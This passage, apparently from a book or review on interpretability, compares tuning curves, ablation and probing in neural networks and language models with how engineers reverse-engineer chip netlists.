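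Neuroscientists can't calculate this gradient for a living neuron, but they can search by trial and error. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) analysed experiments in which a computer generated images from lists of 4,096 numbers, showed them to a monkey, and used a neuron's firing rate to choose the next images. Once the search had settled on a best image, the experimenters also showed images from a grid around it, which gave a two-dimensional version of a tuning curve.

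One search for the image that most strongly activates a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex ended at a round, pinkish-red object. A ring of images around this peak all produced 80% of the maximum response. Around the ring, the object's colour changed through the whole colour wheel while its shape stayed about the same, so colour apparently had little effect on the neuron's response. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. Many of the other rings were hard to describe in words.

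Wang and Ponce ran similar searches on 360 units in an image classifier. For each unit, they looked for varied images that produced the same activation, starting either from the image that activated the unit most or from random images. The searches from random images found images that differed more from the most activating one, which suggests that a typical unit has several separate peaks. The peaks were more isolated in later layers. This interpretation assumes that a search from one peak can reach everything connected to it, but the result is still a good reason to start an optimisation from several places.

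### Curve detectors

After describing the curve detectors in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues spent months studying ten of them in layer 3b, a job they had expected to take a week. They used nearly all of the methods above and concentrated on unit 379.

Images optimised to activate the unit always contained curves, even when the researchers required the images to be as different from one another as possible. The researchers then tested photographs and found that the unit was active on 11% of them, usually weakly. Without seeing the unit's responses, one researcher sorted more than 800 photographs from the whole range of activations into four categories: curves at the correct angle, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle, and no curve. Strong activations came almost entirely from the first two categories.

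Weak activations were less clear, and many came from photographs the researcher had put in the last category. Attribution showed that some of these contained faint curves he had missed. Strong activations were so rare that most of the photographs he had classed as curves produced little or no response. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each category contributed to the unit's total activation, which gives strong responses more weight. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers suspected that labelling errors explained much of the rest, but the 55% figure alone would not have shown that the unit detects only curves.

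When applied to photographs, the rotation test described in *Zoom In* gave each of the ten units a bell-shaped tuning curve. Other units that respond to two angles partly filled the gaps between some of the curves.

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers also drew their own curves, an idea they took from experiments on biological neurons. They varied the angle and the radius and found drawings that raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The researchers then drew angles made of two straight lines. Among these angles, a unit responded somewhat when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most when both lines fitted the curve as well as possible. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corner. This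 is good evidence that the units respond to curvature and not only to lines in roughly the right direction.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations. The tuning curves from photographs had looked smooth because each point averaged the responses to many images. They captured the general trend but did not reliably predict the response to a single image.

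Some of the optimised curves also had short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers could not explain these lines, which might come from common objects such as spoked wheels or be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors. A similar search on a neuron in a monkey's V4 had produced a circle with lines pointing outwards, so the pattern may not be unique to artificial networks.

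Together, the experiments are strong evidence that these units are curve detectors. The drawings rule out the clock explanation, the photographs show that the response also occurs in normal use, and optimisation would probably have revealed any other strong preference. The experiments do not show how the network uses the units, and finding that out requires tests of what happens downstream.

### Counting characters in a line

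Language models also have tuned components, including some for properties that aren't labelled in their input. Many texts in a model's training data have lines of limited length, so to continue such a text the model must predict where each line will break. It receives the text as a series of numbers, each standing for a token (a word or piece of a word), with no indication of how many characters the token contains.

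*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text with a maximum line length. In one example, the maximum was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model started a new line. In a similar text about tin, the word fitted and the model wrote it on the same line. To choose correctly, the model has to estimate the maximum length from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

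The researchers first tried probes, simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from the model's activations. They made little progress because they did not know which quantities the model represented separately. They then used dictionary learning and found dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but the examples that activated each feature most strongly looked too similar to show what each feature did.

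The researchers solved this problem by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and adding new ones, with maximum line lengths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. They then plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters since the last line break. Ten features had smooth, hill-shaped tuning curves that peaked at different counts. At the end of the aluminum example, a feature active between about 35 and 55 characters overlapped with another active between about 45 and 65. As the line grows from 45 to 55 characters, the first feature weakens and the second strengthens, so their relative strengths give a more exact count than either could alone.

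Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Different place cells fire in different places, so together they indicate where the animal is. The features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, much as animals distinguish large numbers less precisely than small ones. Other features respond to the number of characters left and resemble boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall. These similarities in tuning do not show that a brain and a language model calculate position in the same way.

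The ten features were parts of a simpler structure. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In the subspace they span, the averages formed a twisting curve with the counts in order along it, and each of the ten features corresponded to a stretch of the curve.

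A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without needing very long vectors. A straight line would have to either squeeze 150 counts close together, where noise could blur them, or make the vectors for high counts very long. A curve also lets an attention head rotate the count so that it lines up with a slightly greater line length, which gives a strong signal when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space precisely.

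A tuning curve shows only that an activation varies with the count. To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers removed the subspace from the residual stream by setting its part of the activation to zero. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. Removing a random subspace of the same size provided the control. In a second test, they left everything else about the activation alone and replaced only the count:

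new activation = old activation − average for the true count + average for count c

Changing c changed whether the model started a new line, even when the researchers made the replacement only within the six dimensions. This is much stronger evidence than the tuning curves because it shows that the model uses these directions as a count.

The researchers also predicted a way to make the model err. Some of the heads that help it count normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to computer code they also attend to the symbols "@@". When the researchers inserted these symbols into the aluminum example, the heads attended to them and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly from code, and in general, pairs that drew more of the heads' attention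 away from the line break had a larger effect.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models whose weights anyone can download. It used 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table shows, for some of the models, how often they predicted a line break where there was one, how much of the variation in the count a probe could predict at the best layer, and how much of the variance in the average activations lay in three directions.

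| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in count predicted | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 36% | 78.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 93.9% |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has several times as many parameters, so size was not the main reason for the differences. T-Tech thinks the training text matters more. In the better models, the averages again formed a smooth curve, and features in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 had hill-shaped tuning curves with peaks across nearly the whole line. But three directions were usually enough, and the layers where the count was clearest came later than in Claude. T-Tech's use of a single line length may explain some of this. The replication did not change any activations, so it shows that these models contain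 a similar count but not that they use it.

### Letting language models do the experiments

People cannot study every feature of a large model by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature from the examples that excite it. T-Tech found that such automatic labels for its position features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with top examples. A model that writes better descriptions would not necessarily solve it, because the examples themselves do not make the count obvious.

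An automatic description is more useful if it leads to a new experiment. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, extended this approach from artificial networks to 438 neurons in the monkey visual area V1 and 205 in V4. They could not show a monkey a million images for every neuron, so they used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond. The procedure was as follows:

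1. The digital twin screened 1.2 million photographs to find the 15 that should excite a neuron most and the 15 that should excite it least.
2. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro described each photograph in detail, then used the descriptions to write a short hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron.
3. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, which the researchers adjusted to suit the neuron's preferred position, size and angle.
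4. The digital twin predicted the neuron's response to the new pictures.

For 96.1% of V4 neurons, pictures based on the hypothesis about what excites the neuron produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. Random photographs did this for about 10% of neurons. The results for V1 were similar. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron brought 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because the simple patterns that suppress V1 neurons are hard to put into words.

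These results are impressive for descriptions that Gemini wrote in one attempt. However, the same digital twin both selected the original photographs and scored the new pictures. If it mispredicts what excites a neuron, a description can reproduce that error and still pass. Testing the pictures on the monkeys would remove this problem.

A description that is too narrow can also pass the test. If Gemini had described InceptionV1's curve detector as a clock detector, the image generator would have drawn clocks, and the unit would have responded strongly to their curved rims. To find the mistake, an experimenter has to test curves that are not part of clocks, as Olah and colleagues did with their drawings.

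## Does strong selectivity mean that a component matters?

A unit can respond strongly to pictures of cats without the network needing it to recognise cats. Its tuning curve shows only when it is active, and later layers may make little use of that activity. Neuroscientists have long inferred a neuron's importance from its selectivity, a habit Lindsay attributes partly to the days when they could record only one neuron at a time. To test this inference in neural networks, researchers have compared how selective units are with how much ablating them harms performance.

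### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience that compares a unit's favourite class of input with all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_others) / (μ_max + μ_others)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_others is its mean activation for the remaining classes. If a unit averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. When activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the unit has the same average for every class) to 1 (the unit responds to only one class).

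The index ignores the size of the activations. A unit that averages 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else scores 1, although such a weak signal may hardly affect later layers. A useful unit can also score low. Suppose a network sorts photographs into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and one unit's activation is 10 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Its highest class average is 10, and its average over the other nine classes is 50/9, or about 5.6, so the index is only 0.29, even though the unit separates animals from vehicles perfectly. Morcos and colleagues knew of this weakness. They got similar results when they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class.

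### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues studied three image classifiers: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer one for photographs in 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on new images rose. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and the network could lose many highly selective units with little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

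Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalised better depended less on individual units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and ablated more and more units in each. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers. They added that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for simpler properties of an image.

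However, overall performance is a poor test of a specialised unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops, and a loss of 23 points in one class contributes 23/365, or 0.06 points. If removing a unit took one class from 100% to 0% and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would still fall by only 0.27 points.

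For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, some class may do much worse by chance whatever is removed. As a control, the researchers rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. Removing single units generally lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing random mixtures did.

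Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but they also found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. The two results are compatible because a unit that helps a little with every class can contribute more to overall accuracy than a unit that is vital for one.

The worst-hit class is not always the one the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. In networks the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses. Selectivity is therefore a useful clue to what a unit is for, but it was usually not enough to predict the worst-hit class. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage, perhaps because it reflects the strength of the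 unit's signal, which the selectivity index does not measure.

### Training networks without selective units

Ablation shows only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective units at all. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

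A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks with α = 0 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with α = 0. Penalties stronger than that reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing roughly 2 percentage points of accuracy.

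Training could have satisfied the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty was made stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that individual units do not have to be selective, but it is weaker evidence that a network can work without selective combinations of units near its output.

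In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the same researchers suggested that the selectivity of single neurons may be a red herring. That goes too far if it means a selective unit in an ordinary network is unimportant. An engineer can build a half adder entirely from NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, so adders don't need NAND gates. But removing a NAND gate from an adder that has them will still break it. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important for learning during the first few passes through the training data.

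### Units chosen for what they respond to

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for units that respond to objects, materials and colours instead of whole classes. They marked the regions of each image where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, then compared these regions with another network's labels for trees, snow and so on. A unit's score for a concept was

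IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

For example, if a unit's active regions cover 40 pixels, the trees cover 60, and 20 pixels are in both, the score is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25.

In a network that classified scenes, the four units whose removal most damaged recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

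| Units removed from the layer of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units reduced accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. This is good evidence that recognizing each class depends mostly on a small group of units. But the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and only then looked at what they responded to. The experiment therefore shows that important units can be easy to interpret, but it doesn't test whether selective units are important.

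Bau and colleagues tested that inference more directly in a network that generated images of outdoor scenes with churches. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Almost half of the tree pixels also remained, so other units must help to draw trees. The researchers then forced 20 door units to be highly active at chosen places. This often added a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky, so the units' effect depended on the rest of the scene.

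More recent work also finds that groups of selective units can matter. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) identified the 10% of units that scored highest on a test for face selectivity. Suppressing these units made the model worse at recognizing faces, and activating them biased it towards reporting faces whatever the image showed.

For language, the evidence is more mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In another study, ablating a "sentiment neuron", whose activation depends on whether a text is positive or negative, had equivocal effects. Researchers can also find important units without measuring selectivity. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ablated 2,672 of the 36,864 units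 in one type of layer of Pythia-160M, chosen because they matched units in GPT-2. This made the model much worse at predicting text than ablating the same number of other units from the same layers did.

Most of these studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. A class-selective unit usually matters little for overall accuracy, often matters for a few classes, and might not have developed under a different training loss. Researchers mainly disagree about whether selective units are a good place to start an investigation. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that they are, as long as the researcher then ablates the unit and checks each class separately.

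### Selective units and the brain

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) asked whether face-selective units in a network resemble face-selective areas in the human brain. They studied 35 trained image networks and selected units with a localiser from brain imaging. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other categories, by a wide statistical margin. They then compared these units' responses with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 515 photographs.

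After correction for noise, the responses of one person's fusiform face area, a face-selective region, had a median correlation of 0.98 with another person's. The best network fell 0.32 short of the human level. Its units and the brain region both responded more strongly to faces than to other images, but they differed in which photographs produced the strongest responses. For example, the difference between responses to human and animal faces was larger in the networks' face-selective units than in the brain region. Two localisers with different pictures also selected largely different units in the same network.

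Dipani and Ratan Murty next predicted the response of each small volume of brain tissue from a weighted sum of the units' activations. Leaving out all the selective units hardly affected the predictions, while using only the selective units made them much worse. They conclude that the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses.

Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance for a task, but the study did not test the networks' own tasks. Its researchers also fitted new weights after leaving out the selective units, so the remaining units could supply the same information. An ordinary ablation doesn't allow this adjustment because the later layers keep their original weights. The result shows that the remaining units carried information about faces, but not that the networks used those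 units to get it.

### Encoded but not used

A group of units can contain information even if no single unit is selective. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers could still decode what a task involved from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. Decoding means fitting a probe to recorded activity, so success shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the system uses it.

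A network with two units is enough to show the difference. Suppose the network has to distinguish squares from circles, which may be red or blue. Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The units compute

u₁ = s + c

u₂ = s − c

and the output is u₁ + u₂ = 2s, which depends only on shape. A probe can nevertheless read the colour perfectly from u₁ − u₂ = 2c. Both units respond to colour, and ablating either one harms performance. With u₂ set to zero, for instance, the output is s + c, which is 0 for blue squares and red circles. A researcher might conclude from the probe and the ablation that the network uses colour to recognise shapes.

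A researcher can test this by removing the colour and leaving the units otherwise unchanged. Replacing both activations with their average, s, makes the colour impossible to decode, but the output is still 2s. Subtracting the average from each activation instead leaves c and −c, so the colour can still be decoded, but the output is always 0. The output therefore depends only on shape, even though the network encodes both properties.

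Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for a similar difference in the human brain. They trained classifiers to decode the category of a picture from brain activity, then tested whether the same classifiers could predict how people categorised the pictures. They could decode the category throughout the visual system, but activity predicted behaviour in only some regions, most strongly in the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. *Decoding the Brain* argues that a link with behaviour is better evidence than decoding alone but still not enough, because the activity might vary with the behaviour without contributing to it.

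Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, according to a 2021 study by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, which Hu and colleagues cite. One possible reason is that the input already contains many such properties, and training may not remove them. Also in 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property does not necessarily reflect how important that property is to the model's behaviour.

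The line-break experiments are a more recent example of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the character count by removing it, whereas T-Tech only decoded the count in other models.

Removing a property can wrongly suggest that the network uses it if the property usually occurs together with one the network does use. Suppose every square in the example were red and every circle blue. Then u₂ would always be 0, and a probe for colour would have to rely on u₁, which indicates shape equally well. Removing the probe's direction would set u₁ to zero and ruin the output, although the network does not use colour. The researcher could avoid this mistake by including blue squares and red circles. Removal can also make a property that the network uses appear unused, because the probe may miss a second copy of the information that the network can still use.

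Changing a property to another value is often more informative than removing it. If removal harms performance, the cause may be a general disturbance, but changing the value lets the researcher predict a particular new answer. In the example, reversing the sign of s in both units changes the answer from "square" to "circle", while reversing the sign of c changes nothing. Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent by replacing one character count with another.

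## How do engineers recover a chip's design from its wiring?

Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of the 6502, but none of their analyses revealed its adder. Engineers can find an adder in a netlist without switching the chip on. They succeed largely because chip designers and their software tend to produce recognizable patterns in the wiring.

To get the netlist, engineers first dissolve the chip's plastic package in acid, then remove the chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or using a beam of ions. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope in overlapping tiles, which software stitches together and stacks in order. Other software marks the wires and identifies the gates, often by comparing small areas of the images with pictures of known gates. Tracing the wires from gate to gate then gives the netlist, much as it did for the 6502.

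Karadağ and colleagues divide the analysis of a netlist into four steps. Partitioning sorts the gates into groups, and module identification determines what each group does. Algorithmic recovery reconstructs how the groups carry out a computation over time. The last step, sensemaking, establishes what the computation is for.

### Sorting gates into groups

Designers describe a chip as a set of modules, such as a processor core or a memory controller. Software called a synthesiser turns the description into gates and discards the boundaries between modules. But gates in the same module are mostly wired to each other, because the module exchanges only inputs and results with the rest of the chip. Clustering algorithms can therefore look for modules by finding groups of densely connected gates. Gates in the same module also tend to be close together, because long wires slow the chip down.

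Within a module, engineers look for words, which are groups of bits that the chip treats as one number. A 32-bit register consists of 32 flip-flops, memory circuits that each hold one bit until the next clock tick. The netlist doesn't label these flip-flops as a group, so engineers rely on two main clues to identify them. The bits of a word usually go through the same operation, so the synthesiser builds similar logic in front of each flip-flop. A register also usually stores all its bits at once, so its flip-flops share the wire that controls when they store.

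Meade, Jin and colleagues, in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, turn the first clue into a score. To compare two gates of the same type, their program pairs as many similar inputs as it can and calculates

similarity = number of paired inputs / larger number of inputs

If one gate has three inputs and another has four, and the program can match three inputs of the first with similar inputs of the second, the gates' similarity score is 0.75. The program decides whether two inputs are similar by applying the same scoring method to the gates that drive them, and it continues back through the circuit for a fixed number of steps.

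A flip-flop that resembles no other probably belongs to the control logic, which decides what the chip does next, rather than holding part of a number. Meade and colleagues tested this rule on four designs, using settings that caught every control flip-flop. Overall accuracy was between 79.6% and 100%. In the worst case, a small serial interface, their program flagged about a third of the flip-flops as control logic when only a tenth were.

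In *Layout and Dataflow Analysis*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) extend an older program, DANA, which groups flip-flops that share clock signals or that exchange data with the same other registers. They add each flip-flop's position on the chip, which is visible in the microscope images but missing from a netlist. Position alone was not enough, because registers often overlap and some are spread over a wide area. On nine designs, adding position raised the average agreement with the true registers from 0.858 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect. Xu and Pagliarini had tuned their program on those nine designs. On 60 other designs, which are a fairer test, agreement rose from 0.871 to 0.896.

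Both programs benefit greatly from clock gating, because it makes the flip-flops of a register share a clock wire. Designers use it to save power by stopping the clock for registers that don't need to change. When Xu and Pagliarini synthesised the same designs without clock gating, their program's agreement fell to 0.648 on the nine designs and 0.574 on the 60. Clock gating is common, so the higher figures obtained with it are more relevant in practice.

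### Recognising a full adder

Suppose an engineer has isolated a block of gates with three inputs and two outputs. The inputs have only eight combinations, so a program can try them all. For inputs 000 through 111, in order, the first output is 01101001 and the second is 00010111.

| Inputs | Number of 1s | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
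| 011 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the first output plus twice the second equals the number of 1s among the inputs. The block is therefore a full adder, with the sum digit as its first output and the carry as its second.

In practice, nobody hands the engineer an isolated block. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, solve this problem by considering many overlapping blocks. For the output of each gate, their program looks back through the circuit for sets of up to six wires that completely determine its value. It usually finds dozens of such sets. It then works out the table of outputs for each set and looks for it in a library of common functions, such as the full adder's carry:

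carry = (a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (c AND a)

The program ignores the order of the inputs, since a netlist doesn't show which wire the designer called *a*.

Comparing outputs is more reliable than looking for a particular arrangement of gates, because a synthesiser can build the same function in many ways. A full adder, for example, can consist of nine NAND gates or of two half adders and an OR gate. Azriel, Speith and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) that a search by arrangement fails if the circuit differs even slightly from the library's version.

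A matching block may not be there to add numbers. The function that gives the sum digit is also used to check data for errors, and the function that gives the carry can take a majority vote among three copies of a part. The connections between blocks help engineers work out which use is intended. If 32 matching blocks form a chain, with each passing its carry to the next, they are probably a 32-bit adder. Subramanyan and colleagues found 37 adders and subtractors in a floating-point unit by looking for such chains.

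The chain also gives the order of the columns, starting with the lowest digit. It cannot show which of the two remaining inputs in a column belongs to which number, because swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. The engineer has to work that out from the registers the inputs come from.

### Proving that the circuit adds

A chain of full adders might still contain an extra gate that spoils the result for one rare pair of numbers, perhaps because someone sabotaged the design. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing a billion of them per second would take almost 600 years. Engineers use formal equivalence checking instead:

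1. They take a reference adder that they know to be correct and connect it to the same inputs as the unknown circuit.
2. They compare each output s of the unknown circuit with the corresponding output r of the reference, and combine the comparisons into a single value, d, which is 1 if any pair differs:

   d = (s₀ ≠ r₀) OR (s₁ ≠ r₁) OR … OR (s₃₁ ≠ r₃₁)

3. They ask a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, whether any input makes d equal to 1.

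If the solver finds an input for which the circuit and the reference adder give different outputs, the circuit adds those two numbers wrongly. If it proves that there is no such input, the circuit gives the same output as the reference adder on every input.

The solver assumes that d is 1, works out what follows, and rules out a whole group of inputs whenever it reaches a contradiction, so it doesn't have to try them one by one. It can prove that two ripple-carry adders are equivalent by comparing them column by column. Both adders receive the same digits in the first column, so they produce the same sum digit and the same carry. The second column therefore also has the same inputs in both adders, and so on up to the last, which makes 32 steps instead of 2⁶⁴ tests.

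Before running the check, the engineer must match each wire to an input of the reference. Trying every order is impractical, since 64 inputs can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) narrow the possibilities by counting how many outputs each input can affect. For example, in a four-bit adder with no final carry, the lowest digit of each number can affect all four sum digits, the next can affect three, and the highest only one.

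Many circuits also do more than one job. A block might add when a control wire y is 0 and subtract when it is 1, in which case it doesn't always behave like an adder. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore ask a slightly different question, where C is the unknown circuit, R is the reference and x stands for the numbers:

Is there a y such that C(x, y) = R(x) for every x?

In an 8051 microcontroller, this test identified a unit that a search for chains of matching blocks could not have found. The unit could add, subtract, rotate or negate, depending on its control wires.

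An equivalence proof covers every possible input, whereas a tuning curve or an ablation study covers only the inputs the researcher tried. But an equivalence proof doesn't distinguish a ripple-carry adder from a carry-lookahead adder, or show what the chip uses the sum for.

### Finding counters, control logic and ciphers

Engineers use different clues to find other modules. In a counter, each bit changes only when all the lower bits are 1, as in the step from 0111 to 1000. The flip-flop that stores each bit must therefore receive signals from itself and from all the lower flip-flops. Subramanyan and colleagues search for this pattern, then use a solver to check that the flip-flops follow the counting rule.

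The control logic stores the chip's current step in a state register. The next step depends on the current one, so signals from the register loop back to it. Many programs therefore look for groups of flip-flops that can all influence one another. This works if the control logic forms a small, separate loop. In many real designs, however, the control logic and the data affect each other, so nearly everything belongs to one loop. Klix and colleagues found a single loop of more than 5,000 gates, which was most of their chip.

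Leander, Paar and colleagues had more success in *HAWKEYE* with a pattern specific to ciphers. Many ciphers repeatedly scramble the contents of a state register. For security, each bit must soon affect all the others, and no intermediate results should leak to the rest of the chip. The influence of a flip-flop in this register should therefore spread quickly through the whole register and then stop.

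Their program starts at each flip-flop and counts how many flip-flops that one can influence after one clock tick, after two, and so on. In one circuit for AES, a widely used cipher, the counts for a flip-flop in the state register were 32, 128 and 128, which matches the 128 bits in AES's state. The encrypted result eventually leaves the register, but the program can avoid following it by ignoring connections between flip-flops with different control signals.

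The main test was Earl Grey, an open-source design for a security chip. The program searched the design's 424,341 gates in 44.3 seconds and returned 25 candidates. Twelve were ciphers or related circuits, such as random-number generators, and most of the rest were counters, error-correcting codes and control logic. Also requiring each candidate to form a feedback loop removed four of the 13 false ones. The program missed several circuits for the cipher PRINCE because they do all the scrambling in one pass, without storing intermediate state in a register.

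A person can check 25 candidates but not 424,341 gates. Leander and colleagues mention an earlier team that manually analysed the cipher in the Mifare Classic, a contactless card chip, but that netlist had only about 400 gates. The search Leander and colleagues developed also needs no library, so it should be able to find secret ciphers that nobody has described, though they tested it only on published ones.

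### From modules to an algorithm

An engineer who has found an adder and several registers still doesn't know which register feeds the adder at which step. Listing every state the chip can be in and what follows it is impractical, because 100 flip-flops have more than 10³⁰ possible states. Klix and colleagues instead recorded what their chip did in use.

The chip, which Apple calls Maggie, was an FPGA from an iPhone 7. An FPGA's logic is set by a configuration file instead of being fixed in the factory. Klix and colleagues converted the configuration file from Apple's publicly available firmware into a netlist of 5,046 gates, without acid or a microscope. They already knew from leaked diagrams and patents that Maggie controls the phone's vibration motor, but they didn't know how.

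The engineers first found the arithmetic circuits and registers, and worked out the order of the bits in most words. Where the order wasn't obvious, they could often infer it from a neighbouring module. For instance, if an adder's lowest output bit goes to a flip-flop, that flip-flop probably holds the lowest bit of the register. Automatic methods and manual work together assigned 83% of the gates to a structure.

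The researchers then placed a small circuit board between Maggie and the phone, recorded the signals passing in and out, and fed the recordings into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation went through only the states that the chip actually reaches. For each multiplication, the researchers traced the inputs back to the registers or memory that supplied them. They wrote the results as equations and then as a Python program, and checked the program's outputs against the recordings.

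Jonas and Kording also had a simulation that gave the state of every component, but they analysed its output as transistors switching on and off. Klix and colleagues already knew which wires formed a number and which modules it passed through, so they could read the same kind of data as a series of calculations.

The Python program let the reverse engineers make sense of the circuit because they could give it to a signal processing expert who didn't need to know anything about the netlist. The program contained standard filters and a controller that corrects differences between the motor's actual and desired movement.

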